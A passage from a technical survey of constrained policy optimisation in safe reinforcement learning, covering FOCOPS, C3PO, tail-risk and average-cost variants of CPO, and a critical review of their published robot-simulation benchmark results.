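SB-TRPO takes the same step in both of its columns because its formula doesn't contain $c$. With a limit of zero, the −0.10 would be a negative cost. That is impossible, so the linear prediction must be wrong there.

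### FOCOPS: the best policy in closed form

The methods so far all use $H$, and therefore conjugate gradients and damping. FOCOPS, introduced in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020), avoids $H$ by first solving CPO's problem for the action probabilities themselves and then fitting the network to the solution.

In terms of action probabilities the problem is convex, because the surrogate reward and cost are linear and KL divergence is convex. If the current policy is feasible, attaching a multiplier $\nu$ to the cost limit and $\lambda$ to the KL limit therefore gives the exact solution. The problem also splits into a separate one for each state, which is to maximise

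$$\sum_a\pi(a|s)\left[A(s,a)-\nu A_C(s,a)\right]-\lambda\sum_a\pi(a|s)\ln\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_k(a|s)}$$

over probabilities that sum to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to $\pi(a|s)$ has to be the same for every action. So $A-\nu A_C-\lambda\ln(\pi/\pi_k)$ is constant across actions, and solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(a|s)=\frac{\pi_k(a|s)}{Z(s)}\exp\left(\frac{A(s,a)-\nu A_C(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

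where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In the earlier warehouse corner example, the current policy cuts through with probability 0.2, and the cost advantages of cutting through and not cutting through are $+1$ and $-0.25$, respectively. If the corresponding reward advantages are $+0.4$ and $-0.1$, and $\lambda=1$, the ideal policy cuts through with probability 0.29 when $\nu=0$ and 0.11 when $\nu=1$. At $\nu=0.4$, reward and cost cancel, so the probability stays at 0.2. A smaller $\lambda$ would make the changes at $\nu=0$ and $\nu=1$ larger.

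The right multipliers are the ones that minimise

$$\lambda\delta+\nu(1-\gamma)\left(d-J_C(\pi_k)\right)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k}}\left[\ln Z(s)\right]$$

Since $\pi^*$ solves CPO's own problem, CPO's bound applies to it. But a neural network generally can't represent $\pi^*$, so FOCOPS trains the network to come close, by minimising the average KL divergence from the network's policy $\pi_\theta$ to $\pi^*$. Substituting the formula for $\pi^*$ shows that this divergence is, at each state,

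$$D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_k)-\frac1\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[A-\nu A_C\right]+\ln Z(s)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $\theta$, so it drops out of the gradient. The remaining loss balances reward minus weighted cost against a penalty for moving away from the old policy, and plain gradient descent is enough to optimise it. However, the bound for $\pi^*$ does not necessarily hold for $\pi_\theta$, because nothing limits how much the two policies differ.

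The practical algorithm departs further from the theorem. Computing $Z$ takes too much computation when there are many actions, so Zhang and colleagues fix $\lambda$ in advance and adjust $\nu$ gradually, by the same rule as Lagrangian methods. The exact derivative for $\nu$ has one more term, the average cost advantage under $\pi^*$, which is the predicted change in cost. They set this term to zero, arguing that $\pi^*$ is close to $\pi_k$. The multiplier therefore responds to the cost of the policy that has just run, and FOCOPS loses the prediction of the next policy's cost that distinguishes CPO from a Lagrangian method.

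### C3PO: the barrier as a budget

*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) takes C-TRPO's barrier in the same direction. Its algorithm, C3PO, adds a cost term to the loss of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a 2017 successor to TRPO that needs only first derivatives.

C3PO starts from the logarithmic barrier and gives it a limit of its own, $\delta_B$, separate from the KL limit. Let $u=(m-a)/m$ be the fraction of the margin left after the update. The condition is then

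$$u-\ln u-1\le\delta_B$$

This expression depends only on $u$, so for updates that raise the cost, the barrier reduces to the rule $a\le wm$. Each such update may use at most a fixed share $w$ of the remaining margin. The share solves $-w-\ln(1-w)=\delta_B$, but the user can also choose $w$ directly. The experiments use $w=0.05$, which corresponds to $\delta_B\approx0.0013$.

If the predictions were exact and every update used its full share, the margin would shrink by 5% each time. It would halve about every 14 updates and never reach zero, much like the margin in C-TRPO's continuous flow.

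C3PO enforces the rule with a penalty instead of a constraint. It maximises

$$\text{surrogate reward}-\kappa\max\left(0,\ a-\min(m,wm)\right)$$

The minimum is $wm$ for a safe policy. When a policy exceeds its limit, $m$ is negative and the minimum is $m$, so the penalty applies until the predicted cost returns to the limit. The loss is defined everywhere, and there is no recovery phase. Setting $w=1$ gives P3O, an earlier penalty method that lets each update reach the limit.

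A penalty of this shape can give the same solution as a constraint. Let $\nu^*$ be the multiplier of the constrained problem. Exceeding the constraint limit by $v$ can raise the surrogate reward by at most $\nu^*v$ above the constrained optimum, while the penalty subtracts $\kappa v$. If $\kappa>\nu^*$, no solution that violates the constraint can therefore do better than the constrained optimum. Milosevic and colleagues prove this for convex problems, which covers optimisation over action probabilities but not over network parameters.

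Choosing $\kappa$ is difficult because $\nu^*$ is unknown and depends on the units of reward. In the worked example with $c=-0.1$ and $w=0.05$, the multiplier is about 1.5, so the $\kappa$ of 30 used in the experiments would be ample. If every reward were 100 times as large, the multiplier would be about 150, and a $\kappa$ of 30 would be too small to enforce the constraint. Normalising the reward advantages can avoid this problem, but the multiplier still varies from task to task and from one update to the next.

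### What clipping and early stopping keep of the KL limit

Neither FOCOPS nor C3PO enforces $\bar D_{KL}\le\delta$ as CPO's line search does. FOCOPS measures the average KL divergence after each gradient step and stops training on the batch once it exceeds $\delta$. It also ignores any sampled state whose own divergence is above $\delta$.

Early stopping mostly preserves the limit on average divergence. The last gradient step exceeds the limit, and the published outline of the algorithm doesn't undo it. If that step takes the divergence from 0.0099 to 0.013, the policy ends up 30% over the limit of 0.01. CPO's error term rises by only 14%, because it grows with the square root of the divergence. The filter on individual states is weaker than the strict limit it resembles in TRPO's original theory. It stops a state from contributing to further updates, but the network's parameters are shared,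 so steps made for other states can still change the policy there. States missing from the batch have no protection.

PPO clips the ratio $\rho=\pi_\theta(a|s)/\pi_k(a|s)$ for each sampled action. For reward, the loss uses the smaller of $\rho A$ and the same product with $\rho$ clipped to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. For cost, C3PO uses the larger of the two corresponding products with the cost advantage, so both estimates are pessimistic. A sample stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio leaves this range in the direction that the loss favours.

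If every probability ratio stayed between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, with the common choice $\varepsilon=0.2$, total variation would be at most 0.1 in any state. The bound on the error in predicted cost would then be only 41% larger than CPO's at $\delta=0.01$, and it would rest on a limit that holds in every state instead of an average over states.

However, clipping does not keep the ratios in the range. Once the robot's probability of cutting the corner rises from 0.2 to 0.24, samples from that corner stop increasing it. Samples from similar corners can still raise it to 0.3, and nothing in the clipped reward term brings it back down. Clipping removes an incentive to move further, which often keeps policies close in practice, but it does not bound the KL divergence and so does not bound the cost. Milosevic and colleagues leave guarantees for C3PO to future work and aim mainly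 for a safe policy at the end of training.

### Idealised and implemented updates

The second column of this table lists results that require an exact solution, an exact flow or unrestricted choice of action probabilities. The third lists what still applies to the code if we ignore sampling error.

| Method | Idealised update only | Implemented update |
|---|---|---|
| PCPO | Limits on the KL divergence, and the cost bounds that follow from them | The step meets the linearised cost limit, with no check afterwards |
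| C-TRPO | A trust region of safe policies only; lasting safety and convergence in continuous time | The bound with $\delta(\beta)$, because the line search checks the surrogate divergence |
| SB-TRPO | Convergence to the lowest cost and the best reward at that cost | Local improvement for short enough steps; the line search rejects any predicted rise in cost |
| FOCOPS | The exponential form, and CPO's bound for it | An approximate limit on the average KL divergence |
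| C3PO | Equivalence of barrier, budget and penalty | No bound on KL divergence or cost |

C-TRPO's bound still applies to modified updates because it holds for every policy whose surrogate divergence is at most $\delta$, however the algorithm found that policy. The code checks this condition before accepting a step. Convergence theorems, by contrast, require each update to be the exact solution of its optimisation problem, which a line search cannot check.

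The inequality behind CPO applies to any pair of policies, so it could also provide a bound for PCPO, FOCOPS or C3PO after an update. A designer would measure the new policy's KL divergence and predicted cost on the batch, then insert both values into the inequality. The resulting bound would be as loose as CPO's own and would still contain $\epsilon_C$, a maximum over all states that none of the five methods measures.

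## Limits on rare high costs and on long-run average cost

CPO and the variants above all limit the average cost over runs. Suppose one policy has a cost of 1 in every episode, while another has a cost of 100 in one episode out of a hundred and no cost in the rest. Both have a mean cost of 1, so a limit on expected cost allows either both or neither. If a cost of 100 means a wrecked robot, only the first policy is safe. A Lagrangian method doesn't distinguish between them either, because its multiplier depends only on the mean cost.

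Standard algorithms do produce policies like the second one. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, ran the final policies of five algorithms for 100 episodes each on simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25 per episode. On PointGoal1, where a robot drives to goals past hazards, CPO had a mean cost of 19 over three training runs, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. That tenth accounted for nearly three quarters of the total cost, and the other episodes averaged less than 6. CPO's policies also performed poorly at the task, with a return of 2.9, compared with about 25 for three algorithms that exceeded the limit, with mean costs of around 50.

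### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Let $C$ be the cost of a single run, so that $J_C$ is the mean of $C$, and let $\alpha$ be a small tail probability. The value at risk, $\text{VaR}_\alpha$, is the lowest level that $C$ exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$. Requiring $\text{VaR}_\alpha\le d$ is therefore the same as requiring $P(C>d)\le\alpha$. The conditional value at risk, $\text{CVaR}_\alpha$, is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs:

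$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_\eta\left\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\,C-\eta)\right]\right\}$$

Value at risk and conditional value at risk can differ greatly. At $\alpha=0.05$, the policy with one disaster in a hundred episodes has a value at risk of 0, because disasters occur in fewer than 5% of episodes. This is better than the harmless policy's value at risk of 1. But the first policy's conditional value at risk is 20, because one-fifth of its worst 5% of episodes cost 100 and the rest cost nothing.

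Both quantities are hard to estimate from samples. With $\alpha=0.02$, a batch of 50 runs contains on average one run from the tail, and the whole constraint gradient depends on that run. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) notes that the noise in sampled gradients of conditional value at risk can grow in proportion to $1/\alpha$.

### Cantelli CPO: a tail limit from two moments

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid sampling the tail by bounding it with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of $C$, which every run helps to estimate. They use Cantelli's inequality, which has a short proof. For any $t\ge0$ and $\lambda>0$,

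$$P(C-\mu\ge\lambda)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(C-\mu+t)^2\right]}{(\lambda+t)^2}=\frac{\sigma^2+t^2}{(\lambda+t)^2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sigma^2/\lambda$, where it equals $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda^2)$. Setting $\lambda=d-\mu$ and requiring the result to be at most $\alpha$ gives

$$B=\left(\frac1\alpha-1\right)\sigma^2-(d-\mu)^2\le0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mu+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}\le d$$

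With a mean of 5, a standard deviation of 2 and $\alpha=0.05$, the lowest limit this policy can meet is $5+2\sqrt{19}\approx13.7$. If costs were normally distributed, the value at risk would be $5+1.645\times2\approx8.3$. The first figure is higher because it is calculated without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. No smaller figure would be safe for every distribution with this mean and standard deviation, because a policy that costs about 13.7 in 5% of runs and about 4.5 in the rest has the same mean and standard deviation.

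The first form of the condition squares $d-\mu$, so it can hold even when the mean is above the limit, which the second form rules out. For example, a policy with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 2 would satisfy $B\le0$ at a limit of 13.7. The algorithm, called Canary, therefore keeps CPO's limit on the mean as a second constraint.

To predict $B$ for a new policy, Canary needs a surrogate for the variance, and the variance isn't a sum of per-step costs. The mean of $C^2$ can be written as one, though. If $y_t$ is the discounted cost incurred before step $t$, then

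$$C^2=\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\left(\gamma^tc_t^2+2y_tc_t\right)$$

With costs of 1, 0 and 1 and no discounting, the three terms are 1, 0 and 3, which add up to $2^2$. The bracket acts as a new per-step cost, so CPO's surrogate applies to it as long as the state includes $y_t$ and $\gamma^t$. Write $\hat J_C$ for the surrogate cost return and $\hat M$ for the surrogate mean of $C^2$. The update then maximises the surrogate reward within the trust region, subject to

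$$\left(\frac1\alpha-1\right)\left(\hat M-\hat J_C^2\right)-\left(d-\hat J_C\right)^2\le0,\qquad \hat J_C\le d$$

Canary adds a third critic, for $C^2$, and a third conjugate gradient solve. If no policy in the trust region meets the limit on the mean cost, Canary minimises the mean cost. If Canary can meet the mean limit but not the tail limit, it lowers $B$ as far as possible without exceeding the mean limit.

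The worst-case bounds follow from CPO's. Let $\xi=\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, and let $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_M$ be the counterparts of $\epsilon_C$ for reward and for $C^2$. With one discount factor throughout and non-negative costs,

$$J(\pi_{k+1})\ge J(\pi_k)-\xi\epsilon_R,\qquad J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\xi\epsilon_C$$

$$B(\pi_{k+1})\le\xi\left[\left(\frac1\alpha-1\right)\epsilon_M+2d\,\epsilon_C+\frac{2\epsilon_C}{\alpha}\left(J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{\epsilon_C}{1-\gamma}\right)\right]$$

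The reward bound requires the current policy to meet both constraints already, for the same reason as in CPO. The bound on $B$ is even looser than CPO's bound on cost. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$, $\alpha=0.05$, a mean of 5, a limit of 13.7 and an $\epsilon_C$ of only 0.01, the last two terms alone allow $B$ to reach about 3,700, while the two quantities compared in $B$ are both about 76. Tangri and Calliess didn't discount costs in their experiments, so $\gamma=1$ and the cost bounds are infinite.

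Those experiments set $\alpha=0.02$ and used 30 random seeds on each of three tasks: an ant robot with a limited battery, a version of PointGoal, and a small grid of ice. The comparison included CPO with a cost of 1 for each run whose total cost exceeded the limit, and CVaR-CPO, a trust region method that limits conditional value at risk. Each cell gives the share of runs over the limit and the reward, both averaged over the second half of training.

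| Task | Canary | CPO | CVaR-CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.2%; 81 | 3.0%; 203 | 3.8%; 123 |
| PointGoal | 1.1%; 4.0 | 6.0%; 12.1 | 1.5%; 6.4 |
| Ice | 1.6%; 0.67 | 4.1%; 0.96 | 2.0%; 0.93 |

Canary kept its average violation rate within 2% in all seeds on the first task and in 87% of seeds on the other two. CVaR-CPO matched it on PointGoal but stayed within 2% in no seeds on the ant task and in 53% on the ice task. But Canary earned 60% less reward than CPO on the ant task and two thirds less on PointGoal.

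Canary succeeds partly because Cantelli's inequality is conservative. At $\alpha=0.02$, the mean must be at least $\sqrt{49}=7$ standard deviations below the limit. The median distance was 6.1 standard deviations on the ant and 5.0 on PointGoal, and every seed on these two tasks ended with $B>0$. The policies broke the Cantelli constraint, but most still met the weaker 2% limit that it is meant to guarantee.

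Tangri and Calliess also show, under several assumptions, that their estimates stay stable as $\alpha$ shrinks if most runs incur some cost. That condition fails for the policy with one disaster in a hundred episodes. Only the disasters provide any information about cost, so the mean and variance are about as hard to estimate as the tail.

### TRC: conditional value at risk with a normal distribution

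*TRC* is an earlier and less conservative approach. Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, assume that the discounted cost of a run follows a normal distribution, for which conditional value at risk has a closed form:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\mu+\frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\,\sigma$$

Here $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. For the example with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, the formula gives 9.1 at $\alpha=0.05$. TRC replaces $\mu$ and $\sigma$ with surrogates and requires the result to stay below the limit. It otherwise proceeds like CPO, including a recovery step that minimises only the estimated conditional value at risk.

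The normal assumption can be far off. Tangri and Calliess measured distances of 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations. At 6.1, a normal distribution predicts violations in roughly one run in a billion, but the actual rate was 0.2%. At 5.0, it predicts roughly one in ten million, but the actual rate was 1.1%.

A separate problem is that TRC's surrogate for the variance keeps the old policy's $V_C$ when the policy changes. Its critic for $C^2$ estimates the sum of $c_t^2+2\gamma c_tV_C(s_{t+1})$ from each state onward, discounted by $\gamma^2$ per step, so the state doesn't have to include past cost. Suppose every run incurs a cost of 1 at the first step and another 1 at the second with probability $q$, with $\gamma$ close to 1. If $q$ rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the mean of $C^2$ rises from 1.3 to 1.6. TRC's surrogate predicts 1.4, which implies a variance of $1.4-1.2^2=-0.04$ instead of 0.16. Canary's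 surrogate gives 1.6 because its state includes the cost already incurred.

This is an error in slope, so smaller steps don't remove it. In the example, a rise in $q$ would even reduce the tail risk estimated by TRC's linearised constraint. The paper's theorem remains valid because it includes an error term proportional to the change in policy, but the algorithm drops that term. CPO also drops an error term, but that term shrinks faster than the step.

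In simulation, Kim and Oh trained three robots to reach goals among hazards, with five seeds each, $\alpha=0.125$ and a limit of 0.025 violations per step. On the simplest robot, the conditional value at risk was 0.017 for TRC and 0.058 for CPO. They computed both figures with the normal formula, so the result doesn't test the normality assumption. Their score, which divides reward by one plus the number of violations, was 12.9 for TRC and 8.3 for CPO. They also trained policies for a wheeled Jackal robot in a separate simulation and tested them on the real robot in a room with obstacles. TRC hit an obstacle in none of ten runs and CPO in four of ten. This is encouraging, but if the two methods were equally safe, a gap that large would still appear about 9% of the time. TRC also earned more reward in this test, 12.5 compared with 3.2 for CPO.

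On some tasks, current methods may all be unable to meet a tail limit. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter constraint on PointGoal1, including critics that predict the whole distribution of future cost. As they tightened each one, the return fell towards zero while the worst tenth of episodes still had an average cost above about 130. But on two simulated walking tasks, an ordinary Lagrangian method with a lower limit controlled the tail without ruining the return. They suggest that the tasks differ in how often a policy can produce episodes that are both safe and successful. Kim and Oh's limit allows the same cost per step as Tetteh and Fleming's, but the two tests use different cost functions and measure the tail differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

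### Long-run average cost

Discounting suits tasks that might end at any moment, but it can hide danger in tasks that continue indefinitely. Suppose the warehouse robot stays out of the forbidden zone for 500 steps and then never leaves it. At $\gamma=0.99$ its cost return is only 0.66, well below the limit of 5. Its long-run average cost is 1 per step, the worst possible:

$$\bar J_C(\pi)=\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac1N\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}c_t\right]$$

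Running CPO with a very high $\gamma$ brings $(1-\gamma)J_C$ close to $\bar J_C$, but it makes CPO's bound on the error in average cost too loose to be useful. CPO's error bound has two factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and multiplying it by $1-\gamma$ removes only one. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\epsilon_C=0.125$, the allowed error in average cost is 1.75 at $\gamma=0.99$, 17.7 at 0.999 and 177 at 0.9999, although the average cost itself can't exceed 1. Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, prove that the bound grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and that TRPO's bound does too. A loose bound doesn't mean that the algorithms fail, and *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* notes that TRPO and its variants perform best with $\gamma$ close to 1.

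The exact formula for the difference between two policies survives without discounting. The advantage now measures how much total cost above the long-run average an action adds. What fails is the lemma on visited states, which relies on discounting to make differences between the policies fade. Zhang and Ross rely on mixing instead, the tendency of a process to forget where it started. They measure it by Kemeny's constant $K$, the expected number of steps to reach a state drawn at random from the policy's long-run distribution, which is the same from every starting state. If $d^\pi$ now holds the long-run shares of time, then

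$$\tfrac12\left\|d^{\pi'}-d^{\pi}\right\|_1\le(K-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\left[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\right]$$

where $K$ is the largest value for any policy. The rest of CPO's proof goes through, and an update that meets the surrogate cost limit $\bar d$ satisfies

$$\bar J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le\bar d+\sqrt{2\delta}\,(K-1)\,\bar\epsilon_C$$

with $\bar\epsilon_C$ defined from the new advantages.

Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2023), in *ACPO*, built a constrained algorithm on this approach. They replace $K-1$ with a smaller factor, $\sigma^\star$, the largest value of $1/\sqrt{1-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ ranges over the eigenvalues of the transition matrix other than 1. But this factor is too small for processes that mix slowly. For example, a robot might choose at each step to stay in its room or cross to the other one, and do the opposite of what it chose once in a thousand steps. If it always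 chooses to stay, it spends half its time in each room. If it instead chooses to cross once in every thousand steps it spends in the left room, the right room's share of its time rises to 66.6%, a shift of 0.166. The average total variation between the two policies is 0.0005, for which ACPO's lemma allows a shift of at most 0.011 and Zhang and Ross's allows 0.25.

Kemeny's constant is safe to use, but it is never less than about half the number of states. For a robot that jumped at random among 10,000 equally likely states, $K$ would be 10,000, even though each state would be independent of the one before. The corresponding factor in CPO's lemma at $\gamma=0.995$ is 199. So the average-cost bound stays finite, but for a robot with continuous sensor readings it is no more useful than CPO's as a numerical guarantee. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025), a thesis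 that includes ACPO, describes ACPO's bound as based on mixing. ACPO's factor would be only 1 for the robot that jumps at random, but the two-room example shows that this factor can't be relied on.

In practice ACPO is CPO with different advantages. It estimates the average cost $\hat J_C$ from the batch and trains a critic $\hat V_C$ on the costs above that average, so the one-step estimate of the advantage becomes

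$$\delta_t=c_t-\hat J_C+\hat V_C(s_{t+1})-\hat V_C(s_t)$$

The drawback is that an error in $\hat J_C$ now affects every advantage estimate. ACPO also changes the recovery step by adding a move against the reward gradient, on the grounds that less reward usually means less cost in these tasks. With the paper's weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the earlier worked example gives a step of $(-0.18,-0.04)$. This step lowers reward by 0.70 and cost by 0.36, whereas CPO's step lowers reward by 0.60 and cost by 0.40.

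Agnihotri and colleagues compared the average reward and cost of ACPO, CPO and PCPO over five runs per task. On a task where a point-like robot gathers some objects and avoids others, ACPO's average reward was 52.5% higher than CPO's and 36.1% higher than PCPO's, without more violations. With an ant robot, the gains were 41.1% and 61.5%. On two traffic control tasks, ACPO went over its cost limit more but still did better than the alternatives. CPO and PCPO, which use discounting, ran at $\gamma=0.999$, and Zhang and Ross report that discounted algorithms typically break down when $\gamma$ gets too close to 1. Achiam and colleagues used 0.995 for CPO, so part of ACPO's lead may reflect a discount factor that was unfavourable to the other two methods.

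## Experiments by the authors of the methods

CPO's error bound is too loose to show whether costs stay near the limit in practice, so the evidence for these methods comes largely from experiments. The researchers who designed the algorithms ran many of these experiments. They know how to tune their own method, and they choose the tasks, the cost limit, the competing methods and the measures of success. All four studies here trained and tested their policies in simulation.

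### CPO on the Circle and Gather tasks

In 2017, Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks, Circle and Gather. A point-like vehicle and a four-legged "ant" were tested on both, and a simple humanoid only on Circle. In Circle, a robot earns reward for moving fast along a wide circle and incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a narrow strip through the middle. For the vehicle, the circle has a radius of 15 and the strip is 5 wide, so almost nine tenths of the circle lies outside the strip. In Gather, a robot earns a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb.

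| Task | Seeds | Steps per update | Steps per run | Runs per update | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 5 | 50,000 | 50–65 | 770–1,000 | 5 |
| Point-Gather | 5 | 50,000 | 15 | 3,333 | 0.1 |
| Ant-Circle | 10 | 100,000 | 500 | 200 | 10 |
| Ant-Gather | 10 | 100,000 | 500 | 200 | 0.2 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 10 |

One baseline was TRPO without a cost limit. Its policies broke the limits, which confirms that meeting them required a change of behaviour. The other was a Lagrangian method with the same trust region, line search and settings as CPO, so it differed from CPO only in how it set the cost multiplier.

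The results are learning curves rather than tables. On the two point-robot tasks, CPO brought the cost to the limit and held it there almost exactly, while on the other tasks it kept approximately to the limit. Part of the reason is probably that each point-robot update averaged the cost over hundreds or thousands of short runs, compared with 50 runs for the humanoid.

The Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit but often overshot or undershot it during training. On Ant-Circle, it roughly satisfied the constraint until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run. The multiplier had adapted to a slow ant, and the cost spiked before the multiplier could adjust. This happened about 35 million steps into training, so a study that stopped at 10 million steps would not have shown the spike.

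A cautious designer might start with a large multiplier and let it fall. Achiam and colleagues tried an initial value of 1,000 on the point-robot tasks, which kept the policy safe but could greatly reduce its reward. At their learning rate of 0.01 and a limit of 5, the multiplier can fall by at most 0.05 per update, when the cost is zero, so it would need at least 20,000 updates to reach zero. With the limit of 0.1 in Point-Gather, it would need at least a million. The test was therefore close to one of a fixed penalty of 1,000, and a starting value of 10 might have done much better.

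Except on Point-Gather, the main curves plot the shaped cost, which adds predicted danger to the true cost. When a curve is at the limit, the true cost is therefore at or below the limit, but the curve doesn't show how far below. Part of a spike in the shaped cost may also be predicted danger rather than actual violations.

In a separate test, Achiam and colleagues measured the true cost with and without shaping. CPO slightly exceeded the limit without shaping, and adding it removed almost all of the excess. The margin from shaping therefore made up for most of CPO's approximation errors on these tasks, but the team didn't compare shaping with simply lowering the limit.

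Achiam et al. also trained TRPO with a fixed penalty equal to the shaped cost multiplied by a weight of 1, 5 or 50. On Ant-Circle, a weight of 1 produced fast policies with very high costs, and with a weight of 5 the policies never learned to earn any reward. CPO reached a workable trade-off without a search over weights. This is good evidence that the right weight is hard to guess, but a weight of 2 or 3 might have worked, and they didn't report results for one.

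### C-TRPO and violations summed over training

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO, which builds a barrier against the cost limit into the trust region, with nine baselines on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium. This public collection of simulated tasks grew out of Ray and colleagues' benchmark. Four of the eight tasks reward a walking or hopping robot for distance and assign a cost to moving too fast. The other four are navigation tasks that assign a cost to unsafe states such as contact with a hazard. Training lasted 10 million steps, with five seeds per task. Safety Gymnasium's usual limit is a cost of 25 per episode.

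Besides the final reward and cost, the experiments measured cost regret, the sum over all updates of the amounts by which the cost exceeded the limit. With a limit of 25, ten updates at a cost of 30 add 50 to the regret, while ten at a cost of 20 leave it unchanged, so safe periods can't offset unsafe ones.

The table compares C-TRPO with CPO and P3O, a penalty method. Each cell gives the final reward, the final cost and the regret.

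| Task | C-TRPO | CPO | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,099; 18.8; 244 | 3,107; 25.1; 1,324 | 3,123; 21.2; 11 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,834; 20.0; 105 | 2,824; 23.1; 1,142 | 3,020; 27.0; 228 |
| Hopper | 1,669; 20.4; 1,056 | 1,696; 25.7; 3,568 | 1,634; 14.6; 14 |
| Humanoid | 5,513; 12.2; 186 | 5,570; 16.2; 117 | 5,492; 4.2; 0 |
| RacecarCircle | 30.3; 21.7; 1,466 | 29.8; 23.1; 2,247 | 0.9; 13.1; 1,368 |
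| PointGoal | 20.9; 29.6; 2,460 | 20.4; 28.2; 2,532 | 5.7; 17.1; 1,215 |
| PointPush | 0.9; 27.1; 2,626 | 0.7; 28.9; 2,701 | 0.7; 14.1; 832 |
| CarButton | 1.0; 36.8; 6,300 | 1.1; 33.5; 6,067 | 0.2; 40.9; 12,134 |

C-TRPO earned about the same reward as CPO on three locomotion tasks, with 91% less regret on HalfCheetah, 82% less on Ant and 70% less on Hopper. On RacecarCircle it had 35% less regret. Regret differed by at most 4% between the two methods on PointGoal, PointPush and CarButton. C-TRPO had more regret on Humanoid, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The barrier helped most on tasks where speed causes the cost, and made little difference on three of the four navigation tasks.

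Milosevic and colleagues describe C-TRPO as safe at the end of training and CPO as unsafe, based on an average over all eight tasks. C-TRPO's final cost was above the limit of 25 on three tasks, and on two of those it was higher than CPO's. CPO's final cost was above the limit on five tasks, twice by less than 1. The average is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the 40 runs. Only five of those runs were on CarButton, where C-TRPO exceeded the limit by 47%, so they may hardly affect the average. An interquartile mean is a sensible way to compare rewards across noisy runs, but it discards the runs that matter most for safety.

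P3O had the lowest regret of all ten methods on six tasks. Milosevic and colleagues say it sacrificed reward to achieve this, which is true for navigation but not for locomotion. On the four locomotion tasks, P3O earned at least 97% of C-TRPO's reward, and it had less regret than C-TRPO on three of them. C-TRPO's clearest advantage over P3O was on RacecarCircle, where it earned 30 times as much reward and stayed within the limit.

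C-TRPO differs from CPO in two ways: it uses a barrier, and its recovery continues until the cost falls to 80% of the limit. To separate the two effects, Milosevic and colleagues ran both algorithms with and without this recovery rule. The rule reduced violations for both, but C-TRPO without it still had less regret than CPO with it, so the barrier also contributes. They also tested C-TRPO on Ant with random noise added to the predicted cost values. Its regret grew with the noise, while its final reward fell only slightly. Someone who watched only the reward could therefore miss an inaccurate cost critic.

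C-TRPO uses the barrier function $x\ln x$ because it performed best in the paper's experiments. This gives C-TRPO a small advantage over methods whose settings were chosen elsewhere, though probably not enough to explain a 91% reduction.

### SB-TRPO with a cost limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues set the cost limit to zero for every method. Their algorithm, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve a fixed share of the largest possible cost reduction and uses the rest of the trust region for reward. They compared it with ten baselines on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, using the hardest level of the navigation tasks. Training lasted 20 million steps, with five seeds per task.

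They introduced two measures. The safety probability is the share of episodes with no cost. The safe reward is the average return over all episodes, counting the return of any episode with a violation as zero. If a policy gets a return of 10 in every episode but violates the constraint in half of them, its safety probability is 50% and its safe reward is 5.

In Car Goal, a wheeled robot drives to a series of goals among hazards. The table lists six of the eleven methods, from safest to least safe. TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag are Lagrangian versions of TRPO and PPO.

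| Method | Safety probability | Mean cost | Mean reward | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | 89% | 8.5 | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| CPO | 82% | 13 | −0.89 | −0.73 |
| TRPO-Lag | 75% | 16 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| SB-TRPO | 66% | 18 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| PPO-Lag | 45% | 54 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| FOCOPS | 27% | 86 | 6.0 | 1.6 |

The reward in this task depends partly on movement towards the goal, so a negative return means that the robot tended to move away from it. In Wagner and colleagues' videos, the CPO and C-TRPO robots avoided the area with the goals and hazards, which reduces the risk of violations but doesn't complete the task. CPO's policies still caused some violations. If 18% of episodes had violations and the mean cost over all episodes was 13, the mean cost of the episodes with violations was about 72. For SB-TRPO it was about 53, so its violations were more frequent but less severe.

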